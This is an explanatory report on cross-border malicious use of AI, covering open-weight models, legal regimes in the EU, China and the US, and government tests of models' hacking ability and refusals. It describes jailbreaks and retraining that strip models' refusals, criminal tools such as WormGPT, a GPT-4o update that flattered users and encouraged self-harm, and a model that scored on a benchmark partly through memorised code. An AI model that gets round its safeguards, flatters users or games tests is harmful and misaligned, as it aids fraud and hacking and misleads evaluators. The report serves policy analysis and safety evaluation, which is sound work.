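# Malicious use of AI from jurisdictions with weaker governance, and cross-border controls against it

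## What weaker AI governance is and how it is exploited

Malicious use of AI means using an AI system with intent to harm people, organisations or society. It includes fraud, hacking, covert propaganda, making sexual-abuse images, state repression and, potentially, help with biological or chemical weapons. Much of it crosses borders. A person in one country can use a model trained in a second, rent it from a business in a third and target victims in a fourth. Each country has its own rules on AI misuse, and governance is weaker in those where the rules are missing, narrow or poorly enforced. Offenders can exploit this weakness from another country, and the country where the victims live often cannot prevent that by changing its own law.

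### Intent, accidents and attacks on AI systems

The literature on this subject starts with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). It predicted that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper and therefore more common, make new kinds of attack possible, and make attacks in general more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. It also noted that other researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks, and that limiting its spread would be difficult.

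Malicious use differs from an accident in intent. A chatbot that gives a customer false financial advice has malfunctioned, but a person who uses it to write fraudulent investment offers is using it maliciously, even if it works perfectly. *Risk without borders*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, also distinguishes malicious use from "malicious abuse", which means exploiting flaws inside an AI system, for example to make a bank's assistant leak account data. Brundage and colleagues had counted such attacks within their subject. The narrower definition, which excludes them, suits the cross-border problem better because the owner of an attacked system can repair it, while a scam victim usually has no control over the model the scammer used. The two categories overlap in the case of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to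 refuse, because it attacks the model in order to cause some other harm.

A definition based on intent is hard to apply because nobody can determine intent from software alone. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that rely on models from which someone has deliberately removed the training to refuse harmful requests. The paper classed 411 of the applications, a quarter, as openly malicious. The other 1,232 could serve lawful or harmful purposes. A ban on such tools would affect many people who mean no harm, and a law that requires proof of intent will usually apply only after the damage is done.

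### Open and closed weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models published with their code and training data. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers do not publish the training data and code.

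Some safeguards against misuse are refusals trained into a model's weights. The rest run on the host's computers: filters that check requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, checks on who the customer is, and account bans. A person who downloads the weights gets none of the host's safeguards. The developer can publish filters alongside the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable them. Users can also remove the refusals by training the model further. According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a tamper-resistant design can only make removing them more laborious.

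The developer also loses the power to recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which the company cannot recall.

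Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. It concedes that customer checks, filters and oversight of deployment all depend on the developer controlling the interface between user and model, which an open release gives up. An earlier framework for both closed and open models had used these measures to manage intermediate risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because of this loss of control.

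Releasing a model's weights openly is not in itself a sign of weak governance. Open weights let poorer institutions use and study capable models, keep sensitive data on their own machines and adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore recommends that policymakers treat the most advanced open-weight models separately instead of applying one rule to all.

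### Four layers of governance

Rules against malicious use can apply at four layers:

- Duties on developers, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities and building in safeguards before release.
- Rules on distribution, which settle what repositories such as Hugging Face and GitHub must check, refuse or take down.
- Rules on hosts and sellers, meaning the companies that run models for customers and the resellers that pass their customers' requests to another company's model. These rules can require identity checks, monitoring and the closing of abusive accounts.
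- Enforcement against offenders: investigation, prosecution, seizure of assets and extradition.

A state can regulate some parts of AI strictly and others loosely. China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, including security assessments before a model goes into service. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE-Bot, by roughly six months. Yet these rules had not led to equally strict checks on users after launch. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced a 2026 hacking campaign to an operator in the Chinese city of Zhuhai who ran it on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, through DeepSeek's own interface. Unit 42 described the model as having minimal safety controls. The Chinese authorities have acted against some sellers, however. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a report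 for the research nonprofit C4ADS, says they seized the website of a messaging tool called Haiwang SCRM in late 2025 for criminal activity.

The European Union places extensive duties on AI developers, but the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) observes that it can enforce them only if the developer is within its jurisdiction. In Myanmar, governance is weak where the offenders operate. An Associated Press investigation, which DVB (2026) republished, found scam compounds in the country's "lawless borderlands" using software built on American models. The AP found no evidence that the technology companies had broken the law, but questioned how vigorously they enforce their own terms of service.

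So "weaker governance" describes a layer rather than a whole country. A developer's nationality is not much of a guide to the safety of its models either. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports a pilot test of 27 models on requests for help with terrorism. The safest models came from Anthropic in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. The testers asked each question once and never pressed a model after a refusal, so the ranking is rough.

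### Five routes

An offender can exploit these gaps in five ways.

- Running downloaded weights privately. No company sees the requests. Modified open-weight image models, for example, have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues.
- Using a hosted service that screens little. The Zhuhai operator also tried Western tools, but OpenAI's safeguards refused requests that broke its policies, and the company disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. DeepSeek did the work.
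- Buying from a reseller that passes requests to a well-guarded model. KT Smart Translation, a program that scammers in Southeast Asia use, includes a role-play chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.
- Buying a product made for criminals. WormGPT and FraudGPT, which the Elcano Royal Institute names as tools for phishing and impersonation, are the usual examples.
- Acting as a government, or under the protection of one. Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

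Different safeguards apply to each route. A private user of downloaded weights faces only the model's trained refusals, if those remain. When a scammer buys access through a reseller, the original host's filters still work, but the host's customer is the reseller, so the host doesn't know who the scammer is. A government-backed offender may face every technical safeguard but have nothing to fear from the police at home.

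These categories overlap in practice. The makers of KT Smart Translation and the 007TG suite of tools advertised them as software for Chinese businesses expanding abroad. Di Girolamo suspects that the makers designed them for scammers, citing features for disguising identity and heavy marketing on the messaging service Telegram, but does not call this proven. Lightly screened hosts and criminal products also overlap. Venice.ai sells access to mainstream models and to a model it commissioned to refuse almost nothing. 10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub that use Venice's interface or that model, including at least one clone of WormGPT.

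### Harm at home and harm abroad

The victims' location matters as much as the offender's. If they live in the offender's country, the state has jurisdiction, access to evidence and usually a reason to act, unless the state is itself the offender. If they live abroad, they complain to a government that has no power over the offender, while the government that does have power receives no complaints from its own citizens. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a cross-border scam in which a network in Cambodia posed as a dating agency to trap young men in Indonesia.

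Many operations do harm both at home and abroad. OpenAI also describes a user who targeted people in China as well as dissidents and critics around the world. The Zhuhai operator ran the AI agent (a model connected to tools that works through many steps with little human input) against Chinese systems, and personally conducted a more determined campaign against a government body in Malaysia. In the scam compounds, workers use translation software to reach victims abroad, while CloudSeven, another program in the 007TG suite, monitors the screens of the workers, many of whom are victims of trafficking.

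A company that hosts an AI model can close an account without the cooperation of the government of the country where the user is, so it can sometimes act where a foreign police force cannot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes how the company banned a group of linked ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI thinks it very likely that people in Cambodia ran them, probably from the Poipet area, which news reports have often connected with scam compounds. A company cannot cut off users in this way if they have downloaded the model and run their own copy.

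### The comparison with offshore finance

Regulatory arbitrage means placing an activity where the rules are lightest while serving users or reaching victims elsewhere. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023), a security scholar and former intelligence analyst, argued that the practice would spread from finance to AI. He imagined a firm that wants to sell election misinformation to a party in a neighbouring country, though its home country forbids this. The firm splits the operation so that each part falls under a different regulator. A holding company in Bermuda runs the model under licence from an Irish firm, using data from a country with little privacy law and a rented data centre in Brazil, and the profits go to a shell company in Guernsey.

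Nussbaum drew an analogy with shipping. Owners register vessels in Panama or Liberia to escape costly safety, tax and labour rules, even though ships are large and easy to track, and software should be harder to track. Nussbaum also forecast that models, which in 2023 belonged mostly to large firms with reputations to lose, would become smaller and cheaper and spread to less scrupulous organisations. The remedies would resemble those against money laundering, with compliance duties for large technology companies and cross-border task forces, and Nussbaum warned that they might work no better.

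The comparison has held up well for services and sellers. Di Girolamo concludes that a Singapore company, HiSeven, likely operated the 007TG suite. One of its programs was based in Malaysia, and an affiliated virtual payment card service was a trading name of a Seychelles company. KT Smart Translation took payment in cryptocurrency and advertised through at least six near-identical websites. The scammers' victims were all over the world.

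Nussbaum's Bermuda company needs a place where its business is lawful, but sellers of scam tools gain less from light rules than from secrecy and weak enforcement. Scams and cyberattacks were already crimes in Europe before AI, as the Elcano Royal Institute notes, and few countries openly permit them. C4ADS could find no registered company that matched KT's claimed incorporation. Common AI rules would do little against such a seller unless somebody could also identify the owner.

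The term is also applied to developers. OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will move AI development to countries with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes this, pointing to China's binding rules. Resolving this dispute over where companies build models would not settle where offenders get them.

Governments can put pressure on the banks that hold hidden money and the registries that list ships, but copied model weights can be kept on a private computer without any such intermediary. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face, a mainstream repository, along with 8,164 compressed copies made for ordinary hardware. Taking down an original leaves its copies available under other accounts and in other model registries. Of the modified models, 57% derived from Western models and 38% from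 Chinese ones. Modifying and sharing them did not require a lawless country. The figures count repositories, some of which may hold the same weights, and they measure how many models are on offer, not how much harm people do with them.

Offenders have less need of a haven when a model is small enough to run on their own computers. The people who strip safeguards concentrate on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a laptop or a consumer graphics card. Hadley points out that a model of 2.8 trillion parameters is too large for any individual's home equipment, so somebody has to host it, and warns that a stripped model of that size could run as a public service from a "permissive jurisdiction". A haven is therefore useful for the largest models, and Nussbaum's comparison largely applies to them. Tse and colleagues also expect well-resourced groups to be the main danger at that scale,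 though one such group can strip a model and republish it for everybody else. The need for a host may also be temporary, because developers can transfer much of a large model's performance to a smaller one through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Once the smaller model is good enough for an offender's purpose, the offender can run it on a private computer.

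## Working out which rules covered a model

Knowing that an offender used a Chinese or an American model is not enough to determine which laws applied, because five parties can be involved: the developer that trained the model, the distributor that offered its weights for download, the host or seller that ran it, the user and the victim. Some laws also bind companies outside the country that passed them.

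### The procedure

1. Record the exact model and version, its release date and any modification. Some duties depend on the release date, and whoever modified the model may have different duties from the original developer.
2. Name the five parties and place each one: where it is registered, where its servers are and where its customers live. One company can fill several roles. Z.ai develops the GLM models and also sells access to them, while a person who runs downloaded weights at home is both host and user.
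3. For each party, list the law of its own country, then any foreign law that reaches it because it sells abroad or because the harm occurs abroad.
4. Check the exemptions, and check that each rule was in force on the day of the misuse.
5. For each remaining rule, identify the authority that enforces it, what hold that authority has over the party (an office, assets, an extradition treaty) and whether it has ever acted.

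It helps to record the answers to steps 3 and 5 separately, because a rule can plainly apply to a company that no regulator can reach.

A model's licence is a poor substitute for law. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it. Many licences contain no such limits.

### The EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider (roughly, a developer that offers an AI system or model under its own name) that places a product on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and "deployers" (the Act's term for those who use a system) outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. This second rule arguably applies to a foreign scammer who sends AI-written messages to people in Spain, though the Act places few duties on such a person.

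According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, just as offering it through a cloud service does. The Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, or FLOP, and it can generate language, images or video. Providers of such models must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities,
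- give information to companies that build on the model,
- adopt a copyright policy,
- publish a summary of the training data, and
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

The Act's duties aimed at misuse apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model whose abilities match those of the most advanced. The provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can contest the classification by arguing that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests.

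Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative only if their licence is truly free and they carry no systemic risk. A separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, meaning finished applications rather than models, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans or have transparency duties.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so the people who made the thousands of such models that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face will rarely have had a provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle when a modifier becomes a provider.

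The Act also exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Elcano Royal Institute accepts that policing private use would require mass surveillance, but considers this gap especially serious because AI makes crime easier and more rewarding, and because the prospect of prosecution deters few offenders.

The date of the misuse matters because the Act takes effect in stages. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, changed several of those stages.

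| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, for example on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to enforce those duties; most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI output from systems already on the market |
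| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The two new bans are the Act's most direct rules on malicious use by individuals. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks them by marketing a system that is intended to make the banned material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks them by making the material on purpose, even with a lawful system. According to the preamble, safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification", and the provider's duty to correct later misuse varies with how it released the system, including whether the release was open-source.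 The developer of an open image model is therefore unlikely to be responsible if someone else retrains it to make the material, though that person may be if the result is a system and not merely a set of weights.

#### Enforcement so far

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The requests went to more than thirty providers, according to TIC's en la Web (2026), *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict,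 withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such measures could be effective against a hosted service, but not against weights that people have already downloaded.

The EU has limited capacity to enforce its AI rules. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. National authorities supervise most users of AI systems, so they will have to enforce much of the new ban on making abusive images. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of the contact point that each should have set up by August 2025.

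Foreign developers can also decline to sign the voluntary codes that accompany the Act. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed the code on marking AI-generated content. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) notes that no Chinese model developer is among them. The Act still requires these developers to mark such content, but the Commission has to check each one individually.

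#### The Elcano test

The Elcano Royal Institute compared the Act with nine kinds of malicious use and found the coverage very uneven.

- **Barely covered:** biological and chemical weapons, AI agents that someone deliberately sets loose with destructive goals, autonomous weapons, and the concentration of power.
- **Partly covered:** disinformation, fake and abusive content, fraud, and cyberattacks.
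- **Extensively covered:** state surveillance and oppression, through bans on practices such as social scoring and predictive policing.

Elcano's analysis predates the Omnibus, and its complaint that the Act omitted intimate images and child abuse material no longer holds. Its low mark for biological weapons is also debatable, because it counts the systemic-risk duties as generic protection. Those duties are the part of the Act that can make a developer test whether its model would help someone build a weapon. The criticism is still valid for models below the systemic-risk level, since the duties don't apply to them.

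Elcano gives the main reply to its own findings, which is that the EU designed the AI Act to fill gaps in existing law, and other laws already cover much of what it leaves out. Criminal law covers fraud, cyberattacks and bioweapons, the Digital Services Act deals with some online manipulation, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products. Elcano considers this approach sensible within the EU but a weakness in a global model, because a country that copies the AI Act will not get the other laws with it.

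The reply is also weaker in cross-border cases. The laws that fill the gap on fraud and hacking mostly bind the offender, who may be abroad and out of reach. The AI Act's duties on developers and hosts could apply before anyone commits a crime, but they are limited for these offences.

### China

China's main binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whether the model is open or closed. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. It must keep prohibited content out of the model's answers. If it discovers that a user is breaking the law, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user and report the case. Since September 2025, further rules have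 required visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content.

These rules demand a lot of a hosted service inside China, at least on paper. A provider has to act against users who break the law only once it notices them, and this duty did not stop the Zhuhai hacking campaign.

The rules are much less relevant when a foreigner downloads Chinese weights, because nobody is providing a service to the Chinese public. The security assessment may still help indirectly if a developer publishes the same weights it prepared for its domestic service. But *Beyond the Binary* observed in July 2025 that the Interim Measures focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. Registration is therefore no evidence that anyone checked whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

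Voluntary commitments go further on this point. Zhipu AI, as Z.ai was then called, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to assess severe risks, including misuse, and to set limits beyond which they would not release a model. In December 2024, a group of Chinese companies pledged through a national industry alliance to test their models with simulated attacks. Breaking either promise carries no legal penalty, so an analyst should ask for the test results rather than rely on the signature.

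### The United States

Federal policy relies on developers' cooperation. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded President Biden's order on safety standards and reporting. In August 2026 the White House adopted a framework under which developers may submit closed models to the government for review before release, on agreed security terms. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the government does not plan to publish the framework, which includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models. The administration has considered other measures against Chinese open models, including limits on hosting them, but had not settled on any when Axios reported.

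Companies take part in the review to stay on good terms with the US government, a motive that hardly applies to a laboratory in Beijing. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check what the review covers. If they hear that a developer cooperated with the US government, they learn little about which misuse tests its model passed.

The government has used export controls as well as voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 it placed them on a frontier model from Anthropic, and the model briefly went offline worldwide, according to 虎嗅网. The government later withdrew the controls.

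Some US states have binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Both laws apply to developers and do not require repositories to screen the people who download models.

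### A worked example: GLM-5.2

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The model has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, so an offender would normally need to rent servers to run it. Suppose a criminal downloads it from Hugging Face, runs it in a third country that has a law against hacking but no AI rules, and uses it to hack a company in the EU.

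| Party | Location | Rules that apply | Effect on this misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Z.ai) | China | Chinese rules, for its public service in China; EU AI Act, because people in the EU can download the model | Chinese checks focus on content. EU misuse testing is compulsory only if the model has systemic risk |
| Distributor (Hugging Face) | United States | The August 2026 framework leaves released open models alone; state frontier laws address developers | No duty under these rules to vet the person downloading |
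| Host (server rental firm) | Third country | Local business and criminal law | Probably no duty to monitor use of the model |
| User | Third country | Local hacking law; criminal law of the victim's country; arguably the EU AI Act | Clearly illegal, but an arrest depends on the local police |
| Victim | EU | EU and national cybercrime law | Can complain at home, to police who need foreign help |

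The uncertain entry is the first one, since the developer's EU duties depend on how much computing power went into training. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters active at each step by the number of training tokens (word fragments) and by six. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion parameters per token, so it would cross 10^25 FLOP at roughly 42 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (42 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25

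*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.2, so outsiders cannot confidently calculate the model's training compute. The European Commission could still designate it as having systemic risk, since it ranked third among all available models on one general index at release. If the model has systemic risk, the full set of EU duties has applied to Z.ai since release. If it does not, and the open-source exemption applies, Z.ai must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. GLM-5.2 would have needed about 420 trillion training tokens to reach California's compute threshold, so California's law very probably does not apply.

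Which rules apply also depends on who hosts the model. If the criminal had used Z.ai's own paid service, Z.ai would have been both developer and host, and could have seen the requests and closed the account. American companies may offer the model too. In *GLM-5*, the paper on its predecessor, Zeng, Lv and colleagues (2026) thank Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI and Venice, which does little screening, for hosting that model. Companies hosting the same weights can therefore check their customers quite differently, even within one country.

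None of the three regimes is strict at all four layers. The EU has the strictest rules for developers whose models reach the systemic-risk tier, but its AI Act does not require hosts to identify their customers. China has the strictest rules for hosts that serve the Chinese public. Under its framework, the US asks developers to cooperate and does not restrict open distribution. At the distribution layer, none of the rules described here requires a repository to vet people who download general-purpose weights. Hacking and fraud are crimes in all three jurisdictions, but when the offender is abroad, each depends on another government to make the arrest.

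## Testing a foreign model's abilities and safeguards

A government can't tell how dangerous a foreign model is from the laws that covered it, so somebody has to test the model. In the United States this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI has no authority over Chinese developers, but it can still test their open-weight models because anyone can download the weights.

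### How a test works

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), finished about three weeks after the model's release, sets out the method in detail. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. To rule out configuration errors, CAISI checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), one in science and one in mathematics. It warns that tests run on Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

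Testers cannot always run the model themselves. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model and published a joint report on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The report covers only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

Once they have access, testers use ability tests to measure what the model can do and separate refusal tests to measure how often it declines to help with something harmful. They then run reference models on the same tasks, because a score of 21% on a hacking benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing that other models score 40% or 57%. CAISI's reference models for GLM-5.2 included American closed-weight models, which it reached through their cloud services, and other Chinese open-weight models.

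### Hacking ability

CAISI and UK AISI used three main tests of hacking ability on these models.

- **ExploitBench**, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can (a program that takes advantage of the flaw). The score is the share of 16 milestones reached. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.
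- **CTF-Archive** is a set of 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, the puzzles that security specialists use for practice and competition.
- **The Last Ones** is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. By July 2026 GLM-5.2 had about the same hacking ability as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but it was still well behind the leaders. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the CTF-Archive challenges, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%.

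Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

TechInformed points out that the later steps of the 32-step attack need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops at step 17 has probably done less than half the work. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two best publicly released closed models did so in six and seven. An offender can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). However, one success in ten attempts is too little evidence for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly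 be below 1% or above 40%.

The joint report concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had included a route to the end. In a real network, a failed first attempt might alert the defenders and cause the next nine to fail.

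Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after a two-week delay for extra safety testing. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested it on ExploitBench (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 had achieved it on none in July. The table gives average scores on the same 41 flaws. The figure for the leading American models comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

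| Model | CAISI, July 2026 | Joint UK-US test, July 2026 | Japan's institute, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 24% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | | 32% | |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | | | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | | 32.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, limited release) | 57.2% | | |
| Leading US models, unnamed (average) | | 76.2% | |

The scores for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 vary by a few points between testers, so a gap of that size between two models is weak evidence of a real difference. The rise from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is far too large for variation between testers to explain.

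Irregular, a private security research firm, found a similar rise on longer tasks. Its multi-stage scenarios draw on real incidents and require a model to choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on one another and recover from mistakes. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records no successes by GLM-5.2 on these scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10, but on a different set of scenarios, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

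### The 400-point scale

CAISI combines the results of several benchmarks into one score, using a method called item response theory that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then plots ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. (Chess ratings use the same convention.) The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model is d points above another, then on any given task:

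stronger model's odds = weaker model's odds × 10^(d/400)

If the weaker model has a 25% chance of solving a task, its odds are one to three. A model rated 400 points higher has ten times those odds, or ten to three. That is a probability of 10/13, or about 77%, roughly three times the weaker model's success rate. The same 400-point gap would raise a 5% success rate to 34% and a 90% rate to 99%. A 100-point gap multiplies the odds by only 1.8, which raises a 25% rate to 37%.

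The formula can also be used in reverse to convert scores into a gap in points. GLM-5.2's 39.3% on CTF-Archive corresponds to odds of 0.65, and GPT-5.5's 70.5% to odds of 2.39, or 3.7 times as high. That is a gap of about 230 points (400 × log₁₀ 3.7). A proper fit to the individual results would normally give a larger gap, because this shortcut ignores differences in difficulty between the challenges.

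The scale measures performance on benchmark tasks, so a lead of 400 points does not imply ten times as many successful real attacks. It also treats hacking as a single ability, although a model may be good at writing exploits and poor at moving through a network. Kimi K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, so the joint report gives it a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

### Tests that understate or overstate ability

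The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion about GLM-5.3. In its first run the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, worse than GLM-5.2, which had scored 2.80. The logs showed that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scores an exploit, so even a working exploit would have scored zero. The institute then changed three settings, which controlled whether the test software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it and whether the software explicitly switched on the model's reasoning mode. Calls to the scoring tool rose from 19 to 181, and the average score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2, retested with the same settings, improved only to 3.37.

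The institute changed all three settings at once, so it cannot say how much each contributed. But the episode shows that a low score is weak evidence of safety. Before relying on one, an analyst should check that the model was working on the task and that the testers could reproduce the developer's results. Smaller choices also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also reported a higher ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 than the Japanese institute did, about 9.8 out of 16, but it took the best of three attempts at each task, while the institute made one.

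Scores can also be too high. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so the solutions may have been in a model's training data. Irregular studied this problem in a separate test, where GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some runs this code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the knowledge is in the model's weights.

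This makes ExploitBench a poor measure of whether a model can discover unknown flaws. It is a better guide to the danger for people who have not installed a patch, because an attacker can exploit a known flaw whether the model works out an exploit or remembers one. But the test runs V8 on its own. In a real browser, the attacker would also have to get through the sandbox, a barrier that confines a successful exploit.

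### What the models refuse

In CAISI's best-known refusal result, from September 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested. These figures are dated and do not describe Chinese models in general. GLM-5.2 did much better, refusing most of the 30 hacking requests CAISI gave it with a clearly stated malicious purpose, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed.

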